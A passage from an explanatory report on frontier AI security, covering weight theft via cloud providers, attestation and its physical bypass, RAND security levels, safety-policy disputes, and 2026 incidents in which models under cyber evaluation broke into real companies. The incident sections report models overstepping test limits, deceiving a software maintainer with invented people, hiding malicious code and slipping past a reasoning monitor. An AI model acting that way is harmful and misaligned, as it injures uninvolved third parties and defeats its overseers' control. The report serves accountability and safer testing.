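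Maintenance gives more people access to the servers. AI chips fail often, and technicians open the servers to replace them. A chip's memory loses its contents soon after the power goes off, so a removed chip is a poor target, but a technician could attach a device to a running machine. Engineers may also save a copy of a server's memory to diagnose a crash, and that copy can contain weights. Hardware suppliers write the firmware, the basic software that runs on processors, network cards and the small management computer inside each server. Malicious firmware starts before the operating system and can hide from it. Some of the people who could reach the weights therefore work for companies that have no contract with the developer.

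Developers also put controls on their own staff. In October 2024, Anthropic planned to require several people to approve any access to the weights, make that access temporary, and use fake weights as bait for intruders (Anthropic, 2026). These are versions of least access, and they bind people who work through Anthropic's systems, but not a technician with physical access to the hardware.

### Proving what a machine is running

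Confidential computing is meant to hide data from the owner of the machine that processes it. It works roughly as follows:

1. The processor sets aside a protected area of memory and encrypts everything in it with a key that stays inside the chip. The hypervisor can start and stop the protected area but sees only scrambled data.
2. As the machine starts, the chip computes a hash of the firmware and software it loads. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes completely if even one character of the software changes.
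3. The developer's key server, which runs somewhere else, sends the chip a random number. The chip returns a report containing this number and the hashes, and signs it with a private key that the chip's maker vouches for. The random number stops an attacker from sending an old report again.
4. The key server checks the signature and compares the hashes with a list of approved versions. If everything matches, it sends the key to the weights, locked so that only the protected area can open it.
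5. The protected area decrypts the weights and passes them over an encrypted link to the AI chips, which have to pass a similar check.

The exchange in steps 2 to 4 is called remote attestation. If an administrator adds a line of code to the serving program to copy the weights to another disk, the program's hash changes and the key server does not send the key. The altered program then has no decrypted weights to copy.

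Attestation identifies the software but doesn't make it safe. An approved program still passes the check even if it has a flaw that lets a hacker take it over.

Physical attacks are a more serious problem when the suspect owns the building where the servers are kept. In October 2025, American researchers described an attack called TEE.fail. They built a device from ordinary parts for less than $1,000 and placed it between a server's processor and its memory. The processor always encrypted the same data at the same address in the same way, and the researchers used the resulting patterns to recover keys from current Intel and AMD servers, including the key an Intel machine uses to sign its attestation reports. An attacker with that key can forge a report for a machine that has no protection, and the developer's key server will send that machine the key to the weights. Intel and AMD replied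 that they don't claim their products resist physical attacks of this kind.

The developer also has to trust the chip's maker, because the signature is only as reliable as the maker's protection of its signing keys. When Nvidia makes the chips and Microsoft runs them, a dishonest cloud provider would need Nvidia's help, or a mistake by Nvidia, to defeat the protection. But Google and Amazon design their own AI chips, and Anthropic uses both kinds. On those chips, the cloud provider designed the protection that is supposed to keep it out. An independent laboratory could inspect the design, and an independent body could hold the signing keys, but the developer would then have to trust them.

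In tests on Nvidia's H100 chip, confidential computing slowed a large model's answers by only a few per cent, so speed is a smaller obstacle than it used to be. The engineering is a bigger obstacle, because every firmware update requires a new list of approved hashes, staff can't easily look inside a protected machine that has crashed, and a model that spans several chips needs protection on every link between them. Older chips lack the feature, so a developer that insists on it has fewer machines to rent.

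### RAND's five levels

Most current discussion of how well developers should protect weights goes back to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues for the American research institute RAND. They identified 38 ways to steal weights, in nine categories, according to *Picking AI's Brain*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells. The categories include running unauthorised code, using stolen passwords, supply-chain attacks, physical break-ins, and bribing or blackmailing employees. Nevo and colleagues then judged which attacks each of five classes of attacker could carry out, and defined five matching security levels (SL1 to SL5).

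| Level | Attackers it should stop | Rough scale of one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One skilled person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, $1 million |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
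| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

A large cloud provider doesn't fit neatly into any row. Its technicians have insider access, which belongs at SL3, but the company as a whole has more money and more security engineers than many governments. A developer could defend its weights well against criminals and even some spies, but the provider's senior management could still take them.

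Most of the work since 2024 has been on the top level, SL5. In a May 2025 talk (*Security*), Thiergart described a group of about 40 people who wanted to make SL5 possible for American developers within three years. The group has since grown to more than 50 participants, including developers, chip makers and data-centre operators, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposed a national programme with the same goal. In May 2026, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first version of the rules an SL5 data centre would follow.

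The design keeps the weights in enclaves inside a single facility and physically limits how much data can leave, so that a terabyte can't get out even if every other defence fails. Moving weights to another site quickly would require carrying them on encrypted disks. The building would follow parts of the US government's rules for rooms that hold classified intelligence. The designers don't yet know whether AI chips that meet the hardware requirements will be available in time.

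Such a facility would suit a model still in training. But selling a model through three cloud companies in dozens of regions puts the weights in many ordinary buildings. A developer that wants SL5 for its best model would have to give up some customers or serve them all from a few fortified sites.

RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the framework from weights to training methods. It identifies 44 ways to steal those methods and notes that a short conversation or a glance at a screen can be enough. RAND thinks most frontier developers might already follow the practices that the lower levels require, but no public audit has checked whether they do.

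### Which thieves the safety frameworks leave out

Frontier developers publish safety frameworks describing the protections they will add as their models become more dangerous. Anthropic's 2025 version was unusually specific about who might steal its models. Its third level of protection, ASL-3, was meant to stop criminal gangs, terrorists, "corporate espionage teams" and employees, as well as state hackers who don't single out the company. It excluded states that target Anthropic specifically, as well as about ten other groups with similar resources.

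On 14 May 2025, eight days before the standard first took effect, Anthropic widened the exclusions. The standard had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, but now it excluded all "sophisticated insiders". A footnote defined these as insiders who have, or can request, access to systems that process weights. Some critics suspected that Anthropic could not meet the older wording, but they had no direct evidence.

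Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the company's reasons in its change log. The standard was mainly about terrorists who might use a model to make chemical or biological weapons. Large-scale misuse of this kind would require many people to have a model without safeguards, and they would more likely get one by jailbreaking the public version than by stealing weights. Only a few employees could steal the weights. This argument is reasonable for terrorists but weaker for theft by a competitor, because one stolen copy is enough to close a lead that cost billions of dollars.

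OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework requires stronger security once a model reaches "High" capability. It lists general measures, such as limiting staff access, checking suppliers and commissioning outside audits, but does not list which attackers are in or out of scope. It is hard to tell exactly what OpenAI has committed to, so an outsider would struggle to show that OpenAI had broken the commitment.

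The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses RAND's security levels. It recommends SL2 for models that could help with weapons of mass destruction, SL3 for models that could greatly speed up AI research, and SL4 for models that could automate it. RAND's definition of SL3 covers insiders. But Google presents the levels as recommendations for the whole field and does not promise to meet them alone. Google also runs its own data centres, so the people who service its machines are mostly its own staff and contractors rather than a cloud partner's.

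### The dispute over cloud staff

On 18 November 2025, Microsoft announced that it would host Claude, as Amazon and Google already did. The same day, Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued there in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (Habryka, 2025) that Anthropic was probably breaking its own policy. He wrote that weights are only as safe as the companies that host them. Anthropic had promised protection from corporate espionage teams. If a senior executive at Amazon, Google or Microsoft ordered such a team to take Claude, Habryka argued, the team could alter the access logs or redirect a new copy of the model to another machine, and then read the weights from memory. Anthropic had published a paper on changes that would make this much harder, but most of them were not standard practice in data centres.

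Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy head of security, replied that the company applied ASL-3 without exception to every cloud that hosts its models. Clinton would not discuss particular partners. According to Habryka, Clinton later said that the May exclusion of sophisticated insiders addressed the complaint.

Anthropic's Holden Karnofsky also said the scenario was out of scope. He cited a US government definition under which an insider can be anyone with authorised access, whoever employs them. He also doubted that cloud companies have teams for stealing from their partners. He thought the main danger from models at that level came from individuals and small terrorist groups, so the theft Habryka described would add little to that danger.

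Habryka objected that hardly any reader would take "insider" to include another company's executives. On that reading, the exclusion might cover 2,000 to 3,000 people, when Habryka had expected 50 to 100. Karnofsky then said the exclusion was meant to cover only people with authorised access to the weights themselves, most of whom worked at Anthropic, and didn't know why the footnote referred to "systems that process" them. Under that definition, a data-centre manager with physical access to the machines but no permission to read the weights would no longer be excluded, so Anthropic would have to be able to stop that person. Karnofsky believed it could, but added that someone else was responsible for that judgement.

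Habryka had the stronger argument about the policy's text, which listed "internal employees" and corporate espionage teams separately. A rival's executives fit the second description much better. Nobody outside the companies can tell whether Anthropic's defences would really have failed. The two sides disagreed less about the danger than about the wording. Habryka estimated a chance of about 6% that any of the three companies would think such a theft worth trying in the following year, compared the likely scandal to Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests, and didn't call Anthropic's choice especially reckless. Habryka objected that a safety policy is of little use if outsiders can't tell what it commits the company to.

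One commenter wondered whether weak security might be good for the world. A company would hesitate to spend $100 billion on a model that its rivals could steal, and a worried government could examine a stolen copy for dangers. The commenter admitted that this would be a terrible way to audit anyone. Weak security would also let thieves with no interest in safety take the model.

Karnofsky had promised to argue for clearer wording, but in February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the whole policy. It stopped defining future safety levels by fixed lists of controls. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* points out that Anthropic also turned some earlier commitments into recommendations for the industry. The July 2026 version keeps protections at least as strong as ASL-3. It includes security near RAND's SL4 only as an industry recommendation, for models that could help a well-funded team develop new biological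 weapons or that could automate AI research. For models that could automate AI research, Anthropic also recommends protection against malicious insiders with the highest level of access, including the developer's chief executive.

The new text still does not define "insider" in a way that would settle the argument about cloud staff. It also adds an exception under which developers that follow a credible, industry-wide safety regime would not have to treat one another as threats to their weights. The exception makes sense if catastrophe is the only concern, because a rival with equally good safeguards is unlikely to build a weapon with a stolen model, but a theft between two careful companies would still speed up the race between them.

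### What the cloud companies are entitled to see

A cloud provider may be able to learn how a frontier model works without stealing anything. In January 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Google and Anthropic to hand over documents about their partnerships. The FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) describes what its staff found. By then Microsoft had publicly reported investments of $13.75 billion in OpenAI, while Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic and Google had invested $2.55 billion.

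Much of this money came back to the providers as cloud spending. Anthropic had reportedly agreed to spend at least $4 billion on Amazon's cloud and at least $3 billion on Google's. FTC staff call this circular spending, and it limits the investor's risk. One provider noted internally that if its partner ran out of money, the provider could resell the computing capacity or use it itself.

The investors also got some influence. Amazon and Google held non-voting shares, but at least one partnership gave the cloud company advance notice of important decisions. Another partnership effectively stopped the developer from releasing a new model through its own service before offering it on the partner's cloud. Microsoft had an observer on OpenAI's board until 2024.

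The findings on access to information matter most here. Several partnerships gave the cloud company access to the developer's models, training methods or related source code, with rights to test or sell some of it. At least one partnership let the companies place engineers in each other's teams, which a respondent called "the primary vehicle" for passing on technical knowledge. One cloud company saw its partner's revenue trends every week. Another expected the partnership to give it a "crystal ball" for the industry's future computing needs. At least one cloud company planned to train its own models on its partner's output.

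All three cloud companies were also building their own models. One described its partnership as a "bridge" until its own model could compete, and a document from one of the five companies described the risk that a cloud company would end up "cloning" its partner's research. Developers without a cloud investor are also exposed, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft run marketplaces where customers choose among many companies' models. The three can see which kinds of model sell and build similar ones.

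The FTC's staff did not say that anyone had broken the law or misused information. They redacted many details and combined answers from several companies, so readers often can't tell which partnership a finding is about. Two Republican commissioners, Ferguson and Holyoak, partly dissented, and Ferguson became chairman days after the report came out. Troutman Pepper Locke's *Cloud and Competition Policy* (2025), a law firm's analysis, calls the report's significance under the new administration uncertain. The report is still very good evidence because it draws on internal documents that the companies had to hand over.

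The findings also make outright theft seem less likely. After OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive in November 2023, Microsoft's Satya Nadella said that if OpenAI disappeared, Microsoft had the rights, people, computing and data to carry on the work. A company in that position has little reason to steal the weights. The harder problem is that it could misuse knowledge it obtained legally, which encryption can't prevent. As with Meta's purchase of a share in Scale, a current or former partner would find such misuse very hard to prove.

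### Larger stakes and rival landlords

The sums have grown since the FTC collected its documents. Anthropic's future computing commitments, which Mowshowitz puts at roughly $800 billion, are more than 100 times the $7 billion in the FTC's report. Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI after a reorganisation in October 2025. OpenAI agreed at that time to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, and Microsoft kept rights to OpenAI's models until 2032. Google owned 14% of Anthropic, according to court filings in early 2025. Later funding rounds have probably changed these percentages. In the deal that prompted Habryka's post, Microsoft promised to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, and Anthropic promised to spend $30 billion on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft thus has a financial interest in two developers that compete with each other and with its own models.

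Developers also rent computing capacity from companies that are mainly their competitors. OpenAI began renting from Google's cloud in 2025, although Google is one of its biggest rivals. Anthropic rents from SpaceX, whose AI business makes Grok, a direct competitor of Claude.

Contracts this large give the provider a strong reason not to copy the weights. SpaceX could lose $15 billion a year in rent if Anthropic caught it doing so, and a cloud company that owns shares in the developer it stole from would lose money on those too. Other large customers would probably leave as well. These potential losses don't deter an individual engineer who plans to take the files to a new job, as Google's Linwei Ding did with chip designs.

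A provider can also hurt a rival without touching the weights. If SpaceX used its right to cancel at short notice, Anthropic would have to slow its research or turn customers away. FTC staff were also concerned that a cloud company might withhold scarce chips from developers it hasn't invested in. Developers usually protect themselves by renting from several providers, but, as with data suppliers, each additional one increases the chance of theft.

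No theft of a frontier developer's weights through a cloud provider appears to be publicly known. Anthropic found that the contractors who accessed Mythos Preview did not take its weights, and the incomplete weights that an intruder accessed at Fireworks belonged to that company's customers. The best-known leaks of weights had simpler causes. In 2023 Meta gave its first Llama model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted the weights online. In January 2024 the French developer Mistral said that an employee of an early customer had leaked one of its older models. The lack of a cloud case is only mildly reassuring, because copying a file leaves the original in place and the theft could go unnoticed. A provider that did discover one would also have strong commercial reasons to keep it quiet unless a law or contract required disclosure.

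A developer can protect its released and unreleased models differently. A model already sold through three clouds has to be in many data centers, where the practical protections are attested machines, keys that the developer holds itself, and access logs that the provider can't edit. An unreleased model needs far fewer copies, so the developer can keep it at one or two sites, preferably not run by a competitor, although this leaves less computing power to choose from. For business information, the contract can bar the provider's model-building teams from seeing what its cloud staff learn, and let an outside auditor check who has opened the files.

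## When a testing firm's own environment fails

A developer that keeps an unreleased model at one or two sites still has to let outside evaluators use it. During 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google broke into the systems of real companies that had no part in the tests that one of these evaluators, Irregular, was running. Irregular is a Tel Aviv security firm formerly called Pattern Labs, according to ComplexDiscovery. Nobody stole a model or a training secret in these incidents.

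### What the tests were for

Irregular was running capture-the-flag challenges, which human security experts also use for practice. The model gets a fictional scenario and has to work out how to break into another machine on the network and retrieve a hidden piece of information, called the flag. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes one scenario in which the model had to help a malicious employee steal from a medium-sized company's database. The model had to explore the company's systems, find private keys, copy the data and try not to get caught. Developers use results from these challenges to decide what safeguards a model needs before release.

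For the tests, Anthropic switched off the classifiers that normally block help with most kinds of hacking, so that the results would reflect the models' full ability. The models kept their ordinary safety training, unlike "helpful-only" versions. But Irregular was still running more dangerous models than the public could use, and little besides the test environment's containment kept them away from real targets. Anthropic acknowledges in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that the classifiers would have blocked what followed.

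Anthropic told Claude in its prompt that it was in a simulation and had no internet access, but the test machines were online. Anthropic attributes this to a "misunderstanding" with Irregular and a misconfiguration that neither company knew about. OpenAI (2026) also says that its tests at Irregular were meant to be isolated. Irregular agrees that the access was unintentional, but argues that some tests need controlled internet access to be realistic, since real attackers use the internet.

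Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, cites an unnamed source who said that the developers and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards, and that these evaluations typically had internet access. If the source is right, the problem was more than a wrong setting. Irregular may have built a test that normally has internet access, while Anthropic wrote a prompt for one that doesn't.

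The false statement in the prompt made the open connection more dangerous. Designers fill simulated networks with realistic detail, so a real company's login page looks much like a simulated one. A model that has been told it can't reach the internet can easily assume that any real system it finds is part of the simulation. The prompt also set no limits on where Claude could look for the flag.

### What Claude did online

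Anthropic first reported three incidents, the earliest from April 2026. In one, Irregular had given its fictional company a name that matched a real website's address. Irregular normally checks for such clashes, but this site was little known. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated target, found the real company online and attacked it instead. It took passwords and other credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of real data. In all four runs, the model eventually acknowledged in its written reasoning that the company was real, but it never stopped for that reason. In two of them, it argued that the company must be part of the exercise. In a later assessment, Anthropic added that the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

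Claude Mythos 5 went much further. Inside the simulation, it found instructions for new programmers to install a Python package that didn't exist. If Claude published a package with that name on PyPI, the public repository that also carried the malicious versions of LiteLLM, the fictional company's machines would presumably install it. Publishing required an account, which required an email address, which required a phone number. Claude tried to find money, including cryptocurrency, to pay for a phone number, but failed. It then found a free email provider that PyPI had not blocked and uploaded its malicious package.

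The package was online for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One was a security company's scanner, which installs new packages to check them for malware. The hidden code sent the scanner's credentials to Claude, which used them to get into the company's database.

The third incident involved an internal research model about as capable as Mythos 5. It could not reach its target either, so it scanned about 9,000 other targets and broke into one company's application with well-known techniques. It stopped after working out that the application was real. Anthropic thinks this may have been luck, because the model usually continued the attack when Anthropic re-ran it from points in the same transcript.

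### From January to September

Anthropic found the incidents after a disclosure by OpenAI prompted it to check its old transcripts. On 21 July, OpenAI announced that its models had escaped from an isolated test environment through an unknown software flaw and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Claude, by contrast, had used a connection that was already open. Anthropic began its check on 23 July, halted its hacking tests the same day, and had found all three incidents by the next day. It reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, and six of them had led to a break-in. It told Irregular and the victims on 27 July and published its findings on 30 July. The two victims it had managed to reach had not noticed anything.

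The incidents had gone unnoticed for up to three months, but Anthropic found them in about a day once it looked. In August, while preparing files for an outside review by METR, it discovered a set of transcripts that its first search had missed. These contained a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third parties' systems after failing to abort its task. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, had Claude read the 9.2 million that this first pass flagged, and found no other case as serious. The four incidents involved seven runs in total, and the January incident shows that at least one of Irregular's tests was open to the internet six months before anyone noticed.

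Irregular told OpenAI about the problem on 29 July, and OpenAI disclosed it on 4 August. An OpenAI model had attacked a real website that had the same name as the fictional target, and had used credentials it found to operate the site. Meta disclosed its own incident the same week. Claims Journal's *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026) reports that Meta also blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor* identifies Meta's model as Muse Spark 1.1.

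Google confirmed its own case only on 18 September, after the Wall Street Journal had uncovered it. In May its Gemini model had broken into three companies, once by guessing passwords and twice with credentials it found in a public repository. According to Sabin, it stopped each time it identified the company as real. The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) reports that Google had known since the end of July but felt it did not have to tell the public. Google did contact the three companies.

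The total number of victims across all four developers is unclear. Irregular says several customers' models attacked the same poorly protected website, so adding up the developers' figures would probably count at least one company more than once.

### Two accounts of the same failure

Irregular says in its postmortem that all the disclosures stem from one issue in a "single evaluation scenario", which it fixed before the first disclosure. It says the incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns. A round of testing involves thousands of simulations or more, and Irregular typically has 48 to 72 hours to complete it.

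The rate is believable, since six runs in 141,006 is about 1 in 23,500. But both figures include many runs that went as planned in environments where the internet may have been properly shut off. A more useful number would be the share of runs with a mistakenly open connection that led to an attack, which neither company has given.

The claim about a single scenario is harder to accept. Anthropic's first three incidents took place in three different fictional scenarios. One faulty network setting could have affected all of them, so Irregular may be right about a single cause. But the postmortem concentrates on the company name that turned out to be real and leaves out the PyPI package. A better name would not have prevented that attack, because Mythos 5 needed only the open connection and didn't confuse a fictional company with a real one.

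Irregular was also slow to say how many customers were involved. Martin (2026), in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, asked on 7 August whether the problem had affected other clients, and a spokesperson declined to give details. Google already knew by then. Irregular may have owed Google confidentiality, and it says it timed its report to follow its customers' statements out of respect for them. As a result, the public learned about Gemini six weeks later, from a newspaper. Irregular could have said there were other cases without naming the client, unless its contracts forbade even that.

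Martin also questions Irregular's statement that the incidents did not involve "a sophisticated cyber action", given how much effort Mythos 5 put into publishing its package. Both views are fair, because the individual techniques were simple but the model combined them with a persistence that most human testers would have found alarming.

Anthropic also had to revise its account. In July it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' values, because Claude kept writing that it was in a simulation. It later said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude wrote. In follow-up experiments, researchers re-ran Mythos 5 from points in the transcript with clearer signs that the targets were real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but attacked about as much as before, and stopped only when the evidence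 was unambiguous. In a simulated copy of the scenario, it took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models.

These results weaken Irregular's claim that the episode shows nothing notable about any particular model. They also make it harder to blame Irregular alone. The firm left the connection open, but Anthropic had trained the model that exploited it and had switched off the filters.

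METR may be able to settle some of this. Its agreement with Anthropic covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets employees share confidential information with METR. The review was initially set to last eight weeks, with an option to extend. METR does not appear to have published its findings, and Irregular does not appear to have released the white paper on safe testing that it promised in August. METR also runs its own tests, and said at the end of August that an initial scan had found no evidence of models hacking anyone during them.

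It's also unclear whether anyone will face legal consequences. Irregular and three of the developers did not answer when Martin asked whether victims were considering lawsuits or whether the police had been in touch. On 30 September, a US Senate subcommittee held a hearing on attacks by AI agents. METR's president, Chris Painter, told the subcommittee that policymakers need reliable facts about what AI systems have actually done (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*).

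### The same hazard at a public body

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which does not sell its tests to developers, had a similar failure in the same month. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a capture-the-flag exercise that the institute ran 122 times with seven models. AISI had switched off the developers' hacking filters, as Irregular's clients had. Unlike Irregular, it had deliberately connected the models to the internet so that they could download tools as a human attacker would.

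In ten of the runs, the models took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It researched the volunteers who maintained the project, invented several people, and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the model edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. AISI found no resulting harm, but admits that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented harm.

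The runs also affected one another. One agent left public messages offering to cooperate with others on the same challenge, with instructions for using accounts it had set up, and later agents found and used them. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol picked up a GitHub access token that another developer's model had left in public view. An evaluator that runs many copies at once therefore can't assume that a copy that is harmless alone will stay harmless when it can interact with others.

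Nine of the ten runs involved Mythos 5, which AISI ran 43 times, so about one in five of the model's runs went wrong. That is thousands of times the rate in Anthropic's review. Comparing the two rates isn't a fair way to judge the testers, because every AISI run had internet access and some of AISI's prompts wrongly led the model to think that no permitted solution existed. But the rates show that Irregular's "fewer than 1 in 10,000" is a poor guide to what a capable model does with a hard task and internet access.

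AISI noticed the problem much sooner than Irregular did. The exercise began on 25 July. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security team saw data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from, and stopped every run within about an hour. Later that day AISI cut off all its users' access to the models and briefed the National Cyber Security Centre, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. AISI was partly lucky, because the alert came from general security monitoring and nobody was watching the test itself. It didn't notify OpenAI until 3 August.

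AISI was also more open about its mistakes than Irregular. It says how many runs each of the two models made, what they did, and which of its decisions contributed. For example, it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and did not reconsider soon enough as models improved. Irregular's postmortem doesn't give the dates of the attacks, the number of runs or the clients' names. Openness is easier for an institute that doesn't depend on developers for its income, though AISI does depend on them for access to their models.

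### A check that each side left to the other

The two cases have more in common than the difference between an accidental and a deliberate connection suggests.

| | Irregular's tests | AISI's test |
|---|---|---|
| Internet access | Open by mistake | Open on purpose |
| What the prompt told the model | That it had no internet access | Which networks to attack, but not how it could use the internet |
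| Could the model solve the task as intended? | In at least two scenarios, Claude could not reach or had trouble reaching its target | Some prompts wrongly implied that it could not |
| Who noticed | A client, after up to six months | AISI's security team, after three days |

A task that seems impossible is especially risky, because the model is more likely to try something the designers did not intend. Testers can reduce this risk by solving each task themselves before giving it to a model.

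The error at Irregular involved the work of two companies. Irregular had built the test machines, and Anthropic had written a prompt describing them. Each seems to have relied on the other to check that the description was true, though an engineer at either company could have done so in a minute by trying to open a public website from a test machine. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) admits that the company had largely depended on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. Since April, Anthropic had been setting its own computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default, but this work had missed evaluations, and "third-party evaluations above all".

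Catching the problem later, from the transcripts, would have been much harder. The runs behind Anthropic's four incidents each took between 10 and 34 hours. If a round had 5,000 runs and a reviewer needed ten minutes to skim each transcript, the review would take 833 hours, or nearly three days for 12 people reading around the clock. Irregular adds that ordinary security software is little help because it flags nearly everything a model does in a hacking test.

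That is true of what the model does, but much less true of where its traffic goes. If a test is supposed to be sealed, any successful connection to a public internet address is a fault, whatever the model sends. A test that needs the internet can have a list of permitted addresses instead. This kind of check is also harder to mislead. Anthropic found that one of its new monitors, which reads a model's reasoning after the fact, would have missed the Mythos 5 attack because the reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated.

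Sharing a supplier exposed four rival developers to the same mistake, but it also let Irregular warn OpenAI two days after Anthropic reported the problem. OpenAI might otherwise have taken much longer to find out.

### New rules for outside tests

Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of its unreleased models, then resumed them under new rules that it says it also follows. Under these rules, evaluators should by default block every outside connection except the one to the model, and verify this before every evaluation. They should also have the model try to break out of the test environment under close supervision, confirm that each challenge has a solution, and monitor runs as they happen. Anthropic wants prompts to give instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of descriptions, such as "You do not have internet access", which may mislead the model if the connection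 turns out to be open. For its internal tests, Anthropic has built a classifier that blocks an attempted escape, ends the task and alerts a person.

The other developers have published less. OpenAI promised to review how it agrees on a test's scope, approves internet access and lowered safeguards, and learns about incidents. Google worked with Irregular on changes to the firm's testing, and Meta said in August that it was investigating. Irregular has disabled the faulty evaluation. It plans to document each test's set-up with its customers and recheck fictional names before each run, because someone may register a matching domain after the first check. AISI will require a specific reason for internet access and is adding monitoring that can block a model's actions during a test.

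Most of these measures are cheap compared with training a model, but they make tests less realistic. A model that can't go online may look less dangerous than it is, and the developer may then release it with safeguards that are too weak. AISI addresses this with finer control over which parts of the internet a model can reach. This seems better than banning access altogether, although it requires more settings, which testers could get wrong.

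### Why in-house tests are no substitute

Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that the incidents have put firms like Irregular under pressure. Some developers may be tempted to do all their testing themselves. This could avoid misunderstandings with outside testers, but in-house tests can fail in the same way. When Anthropic checked its recent internal evaluations, it found several misconfigured environments that models had made use of, although none of these led to a break-in elsewhere.

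Developers would also lose tests they can't easily replace. Anthropic says outside partners offer more varied scenarios than it could build alone. More importantly, the public would have only the developer's word for how dangerous a new model is. In the AISI case, Anthropic's checks before release had not revealed how far Mythos 5 would go, and a government tester caught the model inventing people to deceive a volunteer.

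Stricter containment could weaken the evaluator's independence if the developer ends up supervising the test. A developer that watches every run live would see the results before the evaluator had analysed them, and could stop a run that was going badly for its model. The contract can prevent this by requiring that alerts about traffic leaving the environment go to both sides at once, while transcripts and scores stay with the evaluator until it has finished its report. It could also make one named person at the evaluator responsible for testing the connection before each round, and have the developer confirm the result of that test.

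## What research on paid auditors shows

A contract can let the evaluator keep transcripts and scores, but that achieves little if the evaluator has its own reasons to soften the report. Hardly anyone has measured this problem among firms that test AI models. Economists have studied it for decades in other industries where a company picks and pays the firm that judges it, such as pollution auditing, credit rating and accounting.

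### When a false report pays

An assessor who finds a serious fault can report it and risk losing the client, or leave it out and risk getting caught. Let *d* be the amount by which an honest bad report raises the chance of losing the client, and *V* the value of the client's future work. Let *p* be the chance that someone exposes a false report, and *L* what the assessor would then lose in fines, lawsuits and other customers. For an assessor who cares only about money, a false report pays when:

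d × V > p × L

Suppose an evaluator expects $5 million of future work from a developer, and an honest, unfavorable report would raise the chance of losing it by 50 percentage points. Honesty then costs the evaluator $2.5 million on average. If a false report has a 5% chance of exposure and exposure would cost $10 million, lying costs $0.5 million on average, so the evaluator would be $2 million better off, on average, by lying.

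The formula ignores conscience, which most assessors have, but it is still useful because each remedy changes a different term. If a third party assigns assessors to clients at random, the client can't punish an honest report by hiring a different firm, so *d* falls towards zero. Back-checks on a sample of the work raise *p*. The table assumes that a back-check always exposes a false report, and that *d* stays slightly above zero under random assignment because the assessor may hope to sell the client something else.

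| Arrangement | *d* | *p* | Average cost of honesty | Average cost of lying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Client chooses the assessor, few checks | 0.5 | 0.05 | $2.5 million | $0.5 million |
| Client chooses, 20% back-checks | 0.5 | 0.20 | $2.5 million | $2 million |
| Random assignment, few checks | 0.02 | 0.05 | $0.1 million | $0.5 million |
| Random assignment, 20% back-checks | 0.02 | 0.20 | $0.1 million | $2 million |

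In this example, random assignment alone makes honesty slightly more profitable for the assessor than dishonesty. Back-checks alone don't, because *p* would have to exceed 25%. Under random assignment alone, a client could still buy a good report with a secret payment of more than $0.4 million. Adding back-checks raises that threshold to $1.9 million.

### The Gujarat experiment

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested both remedies together in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 the state had required its dirtier factories to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visited in three seasons, measured air and water pollution, and sent the results to the factory and the state's pollution regulator.

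The rules already contained several safeguards. An audit team could take on at most 15 plants a year, a firm could audit the same plant for no more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports. But the regulator, the auditors and the factories all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Factories paid about $480 for an audit on average, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about $800 to carry out, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported.

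The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in the regions around Gujarat's two largest cities, Ahmedabad and Surat. A lottery put 233 of them under new rules for two years and left the other 240 under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

- The researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each plant, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900, enough to cover the real cost and a small profit.
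- Engineers from independent colleges repeated 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. They measured the same pollutants at the same places.
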